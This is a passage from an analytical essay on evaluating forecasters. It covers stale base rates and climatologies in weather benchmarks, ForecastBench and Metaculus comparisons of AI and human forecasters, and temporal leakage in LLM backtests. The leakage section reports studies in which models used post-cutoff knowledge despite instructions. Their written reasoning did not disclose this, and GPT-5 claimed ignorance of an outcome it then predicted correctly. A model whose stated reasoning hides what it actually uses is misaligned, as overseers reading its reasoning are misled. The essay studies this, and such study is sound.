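The monthly results are less encouraging, because the latest monthly score predicted the next one better than the historical average did but was worse for choosing a model. To find out why, Thomas and colleagues split each prediction error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to one. If one month's examples are unusually hard, every model's score falls, and predictions of the next month based on those scores will be wrong by a similar amount for all the models, which doesn't affect their ranking. Without the shared part, the advantage of the latest monthly score fell from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3%.

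A change in the base rate can cause this kind of shared error because it makes the questions easier or harder for every forecaster. Comparing forecasters on the same questions from the same period removes much of that error. But someone who wants to know how well a forecaster will do next year, and not just which forecaster is best, still has to predict how hard the questions will be.

Recent tests also helped in choosing training data. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all earlier web text with models trained on only the last five years of it. The latest yearly test correctly identified which would do better the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, a five-year-old test was right 51% of the time, about chance, but on biomedical and scientific papers the test's age made little difference. They don't recommend throwing old data away. Training on recent text usually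 helped with general web pages and biomedical papers, but it had no clear advantage for papers from arXiv, an online archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science.

### The reference climate in weather benchmarks

Evaluators know which way average temperatures are moving and can check their references against decades of measurements, but the references are still old. In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) define a public benchmark for AI weather models whose climatology is the 1990 to 2019 average for each place, day of the year and time of day. They calculate this average from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They note that a 30-year average will include some climate drift, especially for temperature, and they don't correct for it.

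WeatherBench 2's *Official Evaluation* applies this climatology to forecasts for 2020, and Google Research gives the same reference years on the benchmark's website. The middle of the reference period is the start of 2005, more than 15 years before the forecasts. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) used an average for 1993 to 2016 to grade some of their AI model's forecasts for 2018.

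The formula for an outdated base rate also works for temperature. If normal has moved by *d* since the reference period and temperatures vary around it with standard deviation σ, a forecaster who knows only the new normal has a skill in squared error of

*d*² / (σ² + *d*²).

Suppose a place warms by 0.03°C a year, so that the climatology is almost half a degree too cold by 2020. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 3°C, the false skill is about 0.02. For monthly averages with a standard deviation of 1°C, it is about 0.18. An old climatology therefore inflates skill scores slightly for daily forecasts, but much more for forecasts of monthly or seasonal averages.

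The same expression gives the false score in the anomaly correlation, a standard measure in both benchmarks. An anomaly is the difference between an observed or forecast value and the normal value for that time and place. If the normal values are too cold everywhere, most forecast and observed anomalies will be positive, so they will seem to agree even if the forecasts contain no information about the day's weather.

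Most evaluations of AI against physics-based models avoid this problem because they compare the size of the models' errors on the same days, which requires no climatology. But physics-based models change too. Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF. ECMWF upgrades HRES once or twice a year, so a fixed AI model can fall behind it without getting any worse.

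### AI weather models in a different climate

AI weather models learn from past weather, so the baseline they learn can also go out of date. Lam and colleagues looked for this effect by training four versions of GraphCast on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020. On weather from 2021, versions trained on more recent data generally did better, although even the version trained only through 2017 remained competitive with HRES.

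Lam and colleagues suggest that newer versions pick up recent weather patterns, but say the reason is not fully understood. The newer versions also had up to three more years of data. Quantity alone seems an unlikely explanation, since adding the 20 years from 1959 to 1978 brought little benefit in earlier trials. But those older years may have been less useful for other reasons, such as sparser observations.

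Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested a much larger change. They ran ten-day forecasts with GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS, starting from the weather on every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. Compared with 2023, the world was about 1.4°C colder in 1955 and about 1.5°C warmer in the simulated 2049.

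Typical temperature errors were about as large in 2049 as in 2023. They were larger in 1955, but the forecasts were still skilful. Several forecasts did drift towards the climate of the training data. In 1955, the GraphCast and AIFS forecasts warmed by 0.3°C over ten days. In 2049, the AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04°C a day and the Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07°C a day. GraphCast's global average stayed level, but only because excessive warming over tropical oceans offset cooling over land.

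Pangu-Weather's result is harder to interpret because its forecasts also cooled by 0.03°C a day in 1955 and 2023. Nearly half of the cooling in 2049 may be unrelated to the warmer climate. The test may also have been a little easy for the other two models, because the simulation came from a version of ECMWF's physics-based model and both had received extra training on ECMWF data.

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found a similar bias in the present climate. They examined land temperatures forecast by Pangu-Weather (training data ending in 2017) and a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet (training data ending in 2015) for the five northern winters from 2020–21 to 2024–25. Nine-day forecasts were too cold by an average of 0.45°C for FourCastNet and 0.07°C for Pangu-Weather. The average temperatures in both models' forecasts most resembled the real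 climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

The bias was worst for heat. FourCastNet's hottest tenth of forecasts were 0.91°C too cold, while its coldest tenth had almost no bias. Landsberg and Barnes point out that the training data contain two to three times as many examples of temperatures now typical of the coldest tenth of days as of those now typical of the hottest tenth. They also checked a persistence forecast, which repeated the temperature from nine days earlier, and its average matched the current climate almost exactly. This check takes little compute, and it can reveal an outdated normal even in a model whose daily forecasts are far better than persistence.

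Part of the bias could come from a mismatch in the data, because the forecasts started from a US government weather analysis, but Landsberg and Barnes compared them with ERA5, which may differ slightly from that analysis. Such a mismatch would not explain their results for ACE2, an AI climate model that both learned and started from ERA5. ACE2 was 0.35°C too cold for 1996 to 2010, even though its training data included most years from 2011 to 2022 and it received the carbon dioxide level as an input. Its average training year was about 1975. A few recent years in the training data may therefore not be enough to remove the influence of many older ones.

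An outdated climatology would partly hide this fault. A reference average for 1990 to 2019 is too cold, as is a model that has learned an older climate, so the model may look good in comparison.

Other studies have found little or no decline in accuracy. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) reports no significant trend in GraphCast's two-day errors for air pressure patterns between 1980 and 2023, but almost all of those years were in its training data. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) is a better test because it compares years inside and outside the training period. Neither GraphCast nor a newer version of FourCastNet had significantly larger errors relative to HRES after the training period.

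These findings are compatible with a cold bias. If a model's typical error is 2°C, an added bias of 0.35°C raises it only to about 2.03°C, an increase that is easy to miss among ordinary differences between years. Evaluators should therefore report the average error with its sign, as well as the typical size of the errors. They should check the probability forecasts in earlier sections the same way, by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened.

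### Newer weather models

The evidence on extreme weather has changed since these studies. Landsberg and Barnes cited earlier work in which AI models did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events, as one might expect of systems that learn only from the past. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that AI models that give a range of possible outcomes clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat, including new records. This held in every region and at every lead time they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most types of weather.

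*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Many early AI models give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, so they rarely predict a record, while HRES does so much more often. Evaluating only cases where a record occurred favors HRES because its false alarms don't count. When false alarms matter more than misses, the AI models generally do better. The models contained similar amounts of information, and most of the differences in rank came from poor calibration.

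An AI model that forecasts record heat better than a physics-based model could still predict temperatures that are slightly too low on average. But the newer results rule out the stronger claim that AI models generally fail when the weather at a given place goes beyond the range in their training data.

Developers can also retrain more often. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that steers ECMWF's physics-based model towards an AI forecast. Extending the last stage of the AI model's training from 2020 to 2023 improved the system's forecasts by up to 10%. As with GraphCast, it is unclear how much of this gain came from newer data and how much from more data. According to the study, ECMWF's estimates of current weather, which the AI model takes as input, also change when the centre updates its system. A model can therefore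 need retraining even if the climate stays the same.

According to *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Google retrained the production version of the model on data up to 30 June 2026 to include output from a new version of ECMWF's system. The test on live data began the next day and lasted six weeks. WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10% on upper-air conditions over the first week of each forecast. Its predecessor, trained only on data up to the end of 2024, was still about level with the ECMWF ensemble on temperature near the ground.

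Training a model on data up to the start of the test keeps it current, but leaves only a short period for testing. Six weeks of one summer can't reveal a winter bias like the one Landsberg and Barnes found. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a joint comparison of AI climate models, makes the opposite choice. All its models are trained on data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2024. This gives researchers enough data to measure drift, but the models have not learned from the most recent decade.

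## Comparing AI and human forecasters across different years

An AI system tested in 2026 may score better than people tested in 2024 because it is a better forecaster or because its questions were easier. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to separate these explanations in its benchmark, ForecastBench. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024, while AI systems get 500 new questions every two weeks.

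*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) divides its questions evenly between two kinds, which count equally towards the overall score. Dataset questions are generated by a program from public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. Market questions are taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5, the best model in the paper's results in autumn 2025, had no questions in common, so the comparison between them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

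### The difficulty adjustment

For dataset questions, ForecastBench treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and chance:

BSᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + error,

where αᵢ is lower for better forecasters and γⱼ is higher for harder questions. A regression estimates all these effects together from everyone's answers. The adjusted score on a question is the Brier score minus γⱼ.

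Suppose an older model scores 0.20 on the 2024 questions and 0.25 on the 2026 questions. The regression would treat the 2026 questions as 0.05 harder. If the superforecasters scored 0.15 in 2024 and a new AI system scores 0.17 in 2026, the new system is 0.03 better after the adjustment, even though its raw score is worse.

This works only if the older model was as good at forecasting in 2026 as in 2024. If it did worse only because its knowledge was out of date, the questions were no harder and the new system is really 0.02 behind. Ageing models can therefore make newer systems look better than they are. ForecastBench limits the problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

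For market questions, the difficulty of a question is the market's own Brier score:

γⱼ = (mⱼ − oⱼ)²,

where mⱼ is the market price on the day forecasts were due, read as a probability, and oⱼ is the outcome. A forecaster who gives exactly that price has an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score means doing better than the market. This copes well with a changing base rate. If some kind of event becomes rarer and traders notice, the market's error falls too, so nobody gets credit for an easier year.

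The adjustment is fair only if markets are as good at forecasting in 2026 as they were in 2024. If they have improved, matching the superforecasters' old lead over the market takes more skill now.

The comparison also assumes that a forecaster's lead is the same size, in Brier points, on easy and hard questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the superforecasters' lead from ForecastBench's public data. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, a lead of 17% of the market's error. By August 2026 the market's average error over all resolved questions was only 0.0769, and 17% of that is 0.0133. ForecastBench still credits the superforecasters with the full 0.0173, which may slightly overstate their lead.

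With only 57 outcomes, luck could explain much of the difference between 0.1003 and 0.0769. Dominus avoided this problem in a check that grouped questions by market price instead of outcome. Forecasters did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%. The difference was 0.035 for the average forecaster and 0.013 for the 90 entries that had not clearly done worse than the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of prices changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The adjustment isn't neutral in general, but its bias seems to matter little for this comparison.

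### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In March 2026, ForecastBench began publishing its scores on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, and 0.04 becomes 80. Readers pointed out that the index can reward dishonest forecasts, since the best strategy on a single question is to answer 0 or 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues agreed. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging hundreds of questions, so the incentive almost disappears and the ranking stays the same. But the new scale alone moved the Kučinskas team's projection of when AI would match the superforecasters from March to May 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the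 other.

Adjusted scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no real square root. ForecastBench therefore adds back a constant before converting them. For market questions,

index = 100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*)),

where *A* is a forecaster's adjusted score and *C* is the market's average error over all resolved questions. *C* changes as more questions resolve, so the index of a forecaster who made all their forecasts in 2024 can change as well.

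Dominus found a large change between April and August 2026. The calculation can be repeated from the formula:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score (*A*) | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average error (*C*) | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| *A* + *C* | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Index of the best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
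| Adjusted score of the best AI system | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The superforecasters lost 4.7 points even though they made no new forecasts. Dominus reports a 36.9% rise in *C*, which matches the table to within rounding. For scale, *C* would rise by this much if every question had a well-calibrated price of 6% in the first period and 8.4% in the second.

Other sources support parts of this. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and a screenshot of the leaderboard from 20 April both show the April figure of 80.3. The institute's own posts show the superforecasters' overall adjusted Brier score rising from 0.081 in autumn 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026, although some of that rise may come from more of their questions resolving. The values of *A* and the August *C* depend on Dominus's processing of the institute's public files, but with them the formula gives the published August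 scores of both the superforecasters and the best AI system. The April *C* is less certain, because Dominus worked backwards from the index and assumed that *A* was the same then, although one more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, which would have changed *A* slightly.

*C* is the same for everyone on a given day, so it does not affect that day's ranking. But changes in *C* can badly distort comparisons between days. The best AI system's index rose by only 0.8 points between April and August because the questions got harder. If *C* had stayed at its April value, the August system would have scored about 81.5, a rise of nearly six points.

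Percentage differences are unreliable too, because they change with *C*. Good Judgment converted the April scores back into Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the August *C*, the same forecasts would give 0.060 and 0.079, a difference of 33%. The superforecasters' actual Brier score was 0.083, higher than either converted figure. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't depend on *C*.

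### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. This result came sooner than the institute had projected in either autumn 2025 or March 2026.

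The test measured how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% of the time for Cassi's system and 14 to 16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These gaps are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. The institute said that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

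Good Judgment, which employs professional superforecasters, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute had compared constantly improving systems with a "frozen human baseline" of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment says that about eight people forecast each question in 2024, and that even its most basic commissions have at least 16 forecasters.

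These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 scores as the best that people can do, but they don't show that the AI systems failed to match those scores. Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices, and Bastani and colleagues had found GPT-4.5 doing almost exactly that. But Dominus points out that the superforecasters also saw market prices, and that at least one cited the price as a reason for a forecast.

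Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it would lose business if clients believed that AI was as good. Readers don't need to trust the firm to accept its complaint about the old baseline, since the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The firm's claim that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work is harder to assess, because the firm gives no data and calls the sample small.

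A new comparison could settle much of this. The institute announced another superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July post for ForecastBench's evidence of parity, even though Alexander had spoken to people at the institute.

### Answering the same questions at the same time

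Metaculus avoids extrapolation by giving bots and people the same questions in the same season. Ten professional forecasters also answer some of the questions in its bot tournaments, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. To form a bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots with the best total score on the remaining questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Choosing the team on separate questions prevents a bot from qualifying through lucky guesses on the questions used to compare bots with professionals.

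Metaculus grades them with peer scores. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the outcome that occurred, and the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities for it was *g*, then

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *g*).

A score of zero is average, and higher is better. With only two teams, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the other team's probability. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 0.82 times the professionals' probability.

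If both teams knew only the base rate, they would give the same probabilities and score zero, whatever the base rate was. A change in the base rate therefore can't create a lead for either team if both adjust to it equally well. If only one team notices the change, it will earn a lead by using information that was available to both.

These are the bot team's results in the published comparisons:

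| Season | Average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.94) |

The professionals have won every time, but their margin was not statistically significant in the last two seasons. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. Nine had done so in spring.

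Good Judgment's reply to the institute cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". That fairly described the results up to mid-2025, but not those from 2026.

### Comparing one season with another

It is unclear whether the bots really improved so much, because the questions and the opponents both changed between seasons. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. The 2025 tournaments added multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were harder for the bots and may explain why their score fell that year.

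The bots later improved on every type of question, and a change in the mix of types explains little of their overall improvement. In April to June 2025, they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −32.9 on multiple choice and −23.2 on numerical questions. With spring 2026's mix of types, those scores would have averaged about −18, far below the bots' actual spring 2026 score of −1.25.

The base rate could also matter because it limits the size of a lead. On yes-or-no questions, a team that foresaw every outcome would beat one that knew only the base rate by an average of 69 points at a base rate of 50%, 50 points at 20% and 20 points at 5%. Metaculus reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the April to June 2025 bot tournament resolved No, compared with 70% in its main feed.

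A lower base rate could have contributed to the fall in the professionals' lead on yes-or-no questions, from 14.8 points to 2.5 in spring 2026, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it. If their lead is always the same fraction of the largest possible lead, the share of questions resolving Yes would have had to fall from 20% to under 2% to explain the whole drop. That would be about one of the 63 yes-or-no questions that both teams answered in spring.

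Changes in the opponents are harder to adjust for. Metaculus suggests that the professionals got better through practice as a team, and they also have better AI tools for research. The number of bots grew from 96 in mid-2025 to 173 in spring 2026 and 274 that summer, and the best ten bots in a larger field will usually be stronger even if the typical bot is no better.

A bot that stays the same can give some idea of how the field has changed. Metaculus has entered a bot based on GPT-4o since 2024. It came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that its rivals were improving, although its own model, prompt and news source also changed slightly. Even a completely fixed bot's knowledge would age, which is also a weakness of the older models that link ForecastBench's rounds.

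Rankings also depend on which competitors are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of Metaculus's own bots in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In spring 2026, the bot it lists came 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half. By November, Alexander was citing the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

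### Comparisons with the market price

Evaluators can record a new market price for every question without a panel of experts. Market prices are also hard to beat. Dominus compared the market with 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for multiple testing, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

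The test compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. Dominus describes the result as losing to the price shown, which understates how hard the test was. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Using the older price would therefore improve a typical entry's score relative to the price by about 0.008, almost half the superforecasters' lead. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the newer price and 75% no better than the older one.

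Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

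Language models' performance on market questions seems to come mostly from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price. According to Dominus, their typical index was 51.5 without it, about the same as always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

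Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket prices from the same day. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way. The timing is fair, but the races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democratic candidate a better chance than the market did, and all three Democrats won, so one correct view of the national mood could explain much of the lead.

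*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) reports the strongest result for AI against market prices. Murphy's system, BLF, searches the web step by step, updating a written summary of the evidence and a probability as it goes. Its final forecast combines five independent runs. In April 2026 he compared it with four other systems on ForecastBench questions from two rounds in autumn 2025. The simple references were the market price for market questions and, for dataset questions, the historical rate for that source and question type. The table gives the Brier Index without difficulty adjustment, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the reference.

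| Forecaster | Market questions | Difference from price | Dataset questions | Difference from historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or historical rate | 81.5 | – | 58.3 | – |
| BLF | 85.2 | +3.7* | 62.4 | +4.2* |
| Cassi | 82.0 | +0.6 | 59.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | −1.1 | 60.1 | +1.8* |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.6 | −4.9 | 61.4 | +4.7* |
| Foresight-32B | 82.3 | −0.2 | 57.6 | −2.3 |

Only BLF clearly beat the market price, with a Brier score about 36% lower. It did so only when given the price as an input, and a version without the price scored 77.1. On dataset questions, GPT-5 and Grok also beat the historical rate, but that rate is a weaker reference because it ignores the details of each question.

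The market price scored slightly higher than Foresight-32B on the questions Foresight-32B answered. Foresight-32B's overall score is higher, at 82.3 against 81.5, only because it answered one of the two rounds and the price was scored on both. The effect is larger when the question sets differ more. The market price scores 81.5 on Murphy's questions, 72.3 on all the questions that ForecastBench had resolved by August 2026, and 68.3 on the ones the superforecasters answered. The first score uses the older price, which usually lowers the score by about a point. A system could appear to improve or worsen by more than ten points just because it was scored on a different set.

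Murphy also notes that BLF's overall adjusted index of 71.0 is about equal to the superforecasters' 70.9, but warns that the questions and periods differ. His comparison with the market price is more reliable because it uses the same questions for both. It is still a backtest, though, and BLF's lead over the price is only about 0.012 in Brier score. On 200 market questions, knowing in advance that three events the market had put at 20% would happen could account for most of that lead.

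## Information from after the forecast date

A backtest, such as Kevin Murphy's comparison of BLF with market prices, measures forecasting only if the system has no information from after the forecast date. Temporal leakage is any route by which such information reaches the system, such as the model's training, pages found through web search, or the evaluator's choice of questions. A leak can raise the score without revealing any outcomes, because it may be enough for the model to know that some kind of event was about to become more common.

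### Stated and measured training cutoffs

Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer material such as users' preferences between answers. Some developers, such as Mistral, give no date.

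Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it gave the correct date of 15 November, which had become public only on 8 November. The model appears to have used knowledge from after its stated cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues note that they can't confirm this. In October, newspapers had already discussed a possible visit, so the model could have guessed the most likely day.

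Newer studies measure when a model's knowledge ends. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month between January 2023 and September 2026. Guessing gets 25% of them right. A model's accuracy typically starts high, declines over several months and settles at a lower level. They fit a curve with these three phases and define the end of the model's knowledge as the first month at the lower level. They also repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much this date varies.

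| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

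GPT-5.6 Sol has the largest gap, at four months, but the evidence for it is weak. A model that knew nothing after mid-February would reach its lower level by March, which is within the range. The evidence is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which should have reached its lower level in May, but the boundary fell in June in 97% of the resamples. OpenAI also says it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August.

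A model's knowledge can also fade before its stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found that some models stopped recalling market outcomes up to eight months before their stated cutoffs. But an evaluator shouldn't start a test earlier for this reason, because a model whose average accuracy has dropped may still know individual facts. It is safer to use the later of the stated and measured cutoffs and add a margin.

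Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists July 2024 as OpenAI's stated date and September 2023 as the measured one. A model that answers "I don't know" may also still have useful knowledge. GPT-6 Astra chose that answer for 96% of the *FinCutBench* questions from January to September 2026 when it was allowed to, but got 54% of the same questions right when it had to choose an answer.

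### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An evaluator who wants to use older questions might tell the model to answer as if it were still, say, 2019. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this kind of instruction. (Lookahead bias is the economists' term for apparent skill that comes from later information.) They gave Llama 2 70B the opening remarks of 1,000 calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, considering only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist yet, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without the instruction to ignore later information, it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction prevented less than half of these obvious leaks.

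Sarkar and Vafa's other test uses US House elections between 2014 and 2022. Researchers often treat the winner of a very close race as random. The model received both candidates' biographies and was told to use only information from before election day. In races with a margin between 0.5% and 2%, it still picked the winner 70 to 80% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the biographies instead of the model's training, because a biography downloaded after the election might mention who took office.

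These tests can prove that a model uses information from after the forecast date, but they can't rule it out. Even if a model's output never mentions COVID-19, its forecasts might still reflect how most companies did in 2020.

Removing names and dates from the input does not reliably prevent a model from inferring them. GPT-4 identified 70% of the companies from call transcripts with the company names removed. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the dates instead, GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual year.

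In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models more than 400 questions from Metaculus. Without special instructions, the models did much better on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. The remaining 52% may not all be leakage, because the earlier and later questions could differ in base rate or difficulty.

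The paper's comparison of two models on the same questions avoids this problem. The questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. The leak therefore improved DeepSeek's score by roughly 0.07 to 0.09, more than twice the best Claude models' lead over the base rate on recent Polymarket questions.

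Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason step by step made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their explanations, but they had a larger gap between earlier and later questions than the other models did.

Qian and colleagues found the same mismatch between what a model writes and what it can answer. When they told GPT-5 to assume that it was the last day of the month before the event, the share of answers in which it wrote that it already knew the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy barely changed, falling from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for random guessing. For instance, GPT-5 wrote that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly predicted $55.51 from four options.

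### How much training leaks matter

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a test that doesn't require unpredictable events. They ask the model about an outcome, giving it only the company and the date, and estimate how likely it is to have learned the answer in training. They then check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate for the cases it recalls best. The forecasts were more accurate for those cases in two tasks, predicting share returns from headlines and predicting investment from investor calls. In both tasks, the link between recall and accuracy lost statistical significance after the training cutoff.

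But remembering outcomes doesn't always improve forecasts. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of the quarterly earnings figures published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after that point. It also forecast the same figures from financial reports available before each quarter. *FinCutBench* gave an older model the same questions to adjust for changes in difficulty. After this adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were not significantly worse for the later figures. When four models ranked assets by expected return, their performance relative to the older model fell significantly after their knowledge began to decline in the US market, but not in the Chinese one.

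Leakage also mattered little in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). He, Lv and colleagues trained models only on text available at each point in time and used them to predict the next day's share returns from news. The risk-adjusted returns from using these predictions were comparable to those from leading models without this restriction. The effect of leakage depends so much on the model and the task that an evaluator can't correct a backtest by subtracting a standard amount.

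### Knowing the base rate but no outcomes

A model trained on text from after the forecast date may have learned how common an event became, even if it didn't learn any individual outcomes. Suppose that 10% of companies in some industry missed their debt payments each year until the forecast date, and 30% did in the year after. If the model gives every company a 30% chance of default, it has a skill of 0.16 against the old rate of 10%, as in the earlier example of an outdated baseline. But if it learned the new rate from later text, none of that skill comes from forecasting.

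A search for remembered outcomes could miss a leak that reveals only the later base rate, since the model has no individual outcomes to recall. Measuring skill against the test period's own base rate would cancel the leak's advantage, but that rate is itself known only in hindsight. Evaluators can also compare the model's average forecast with expectations at the time, such as market prices from the forecast date. If the average is much closer to the later base rate than those prices were, the model may have had later information, although it could also have been a better forecaster.

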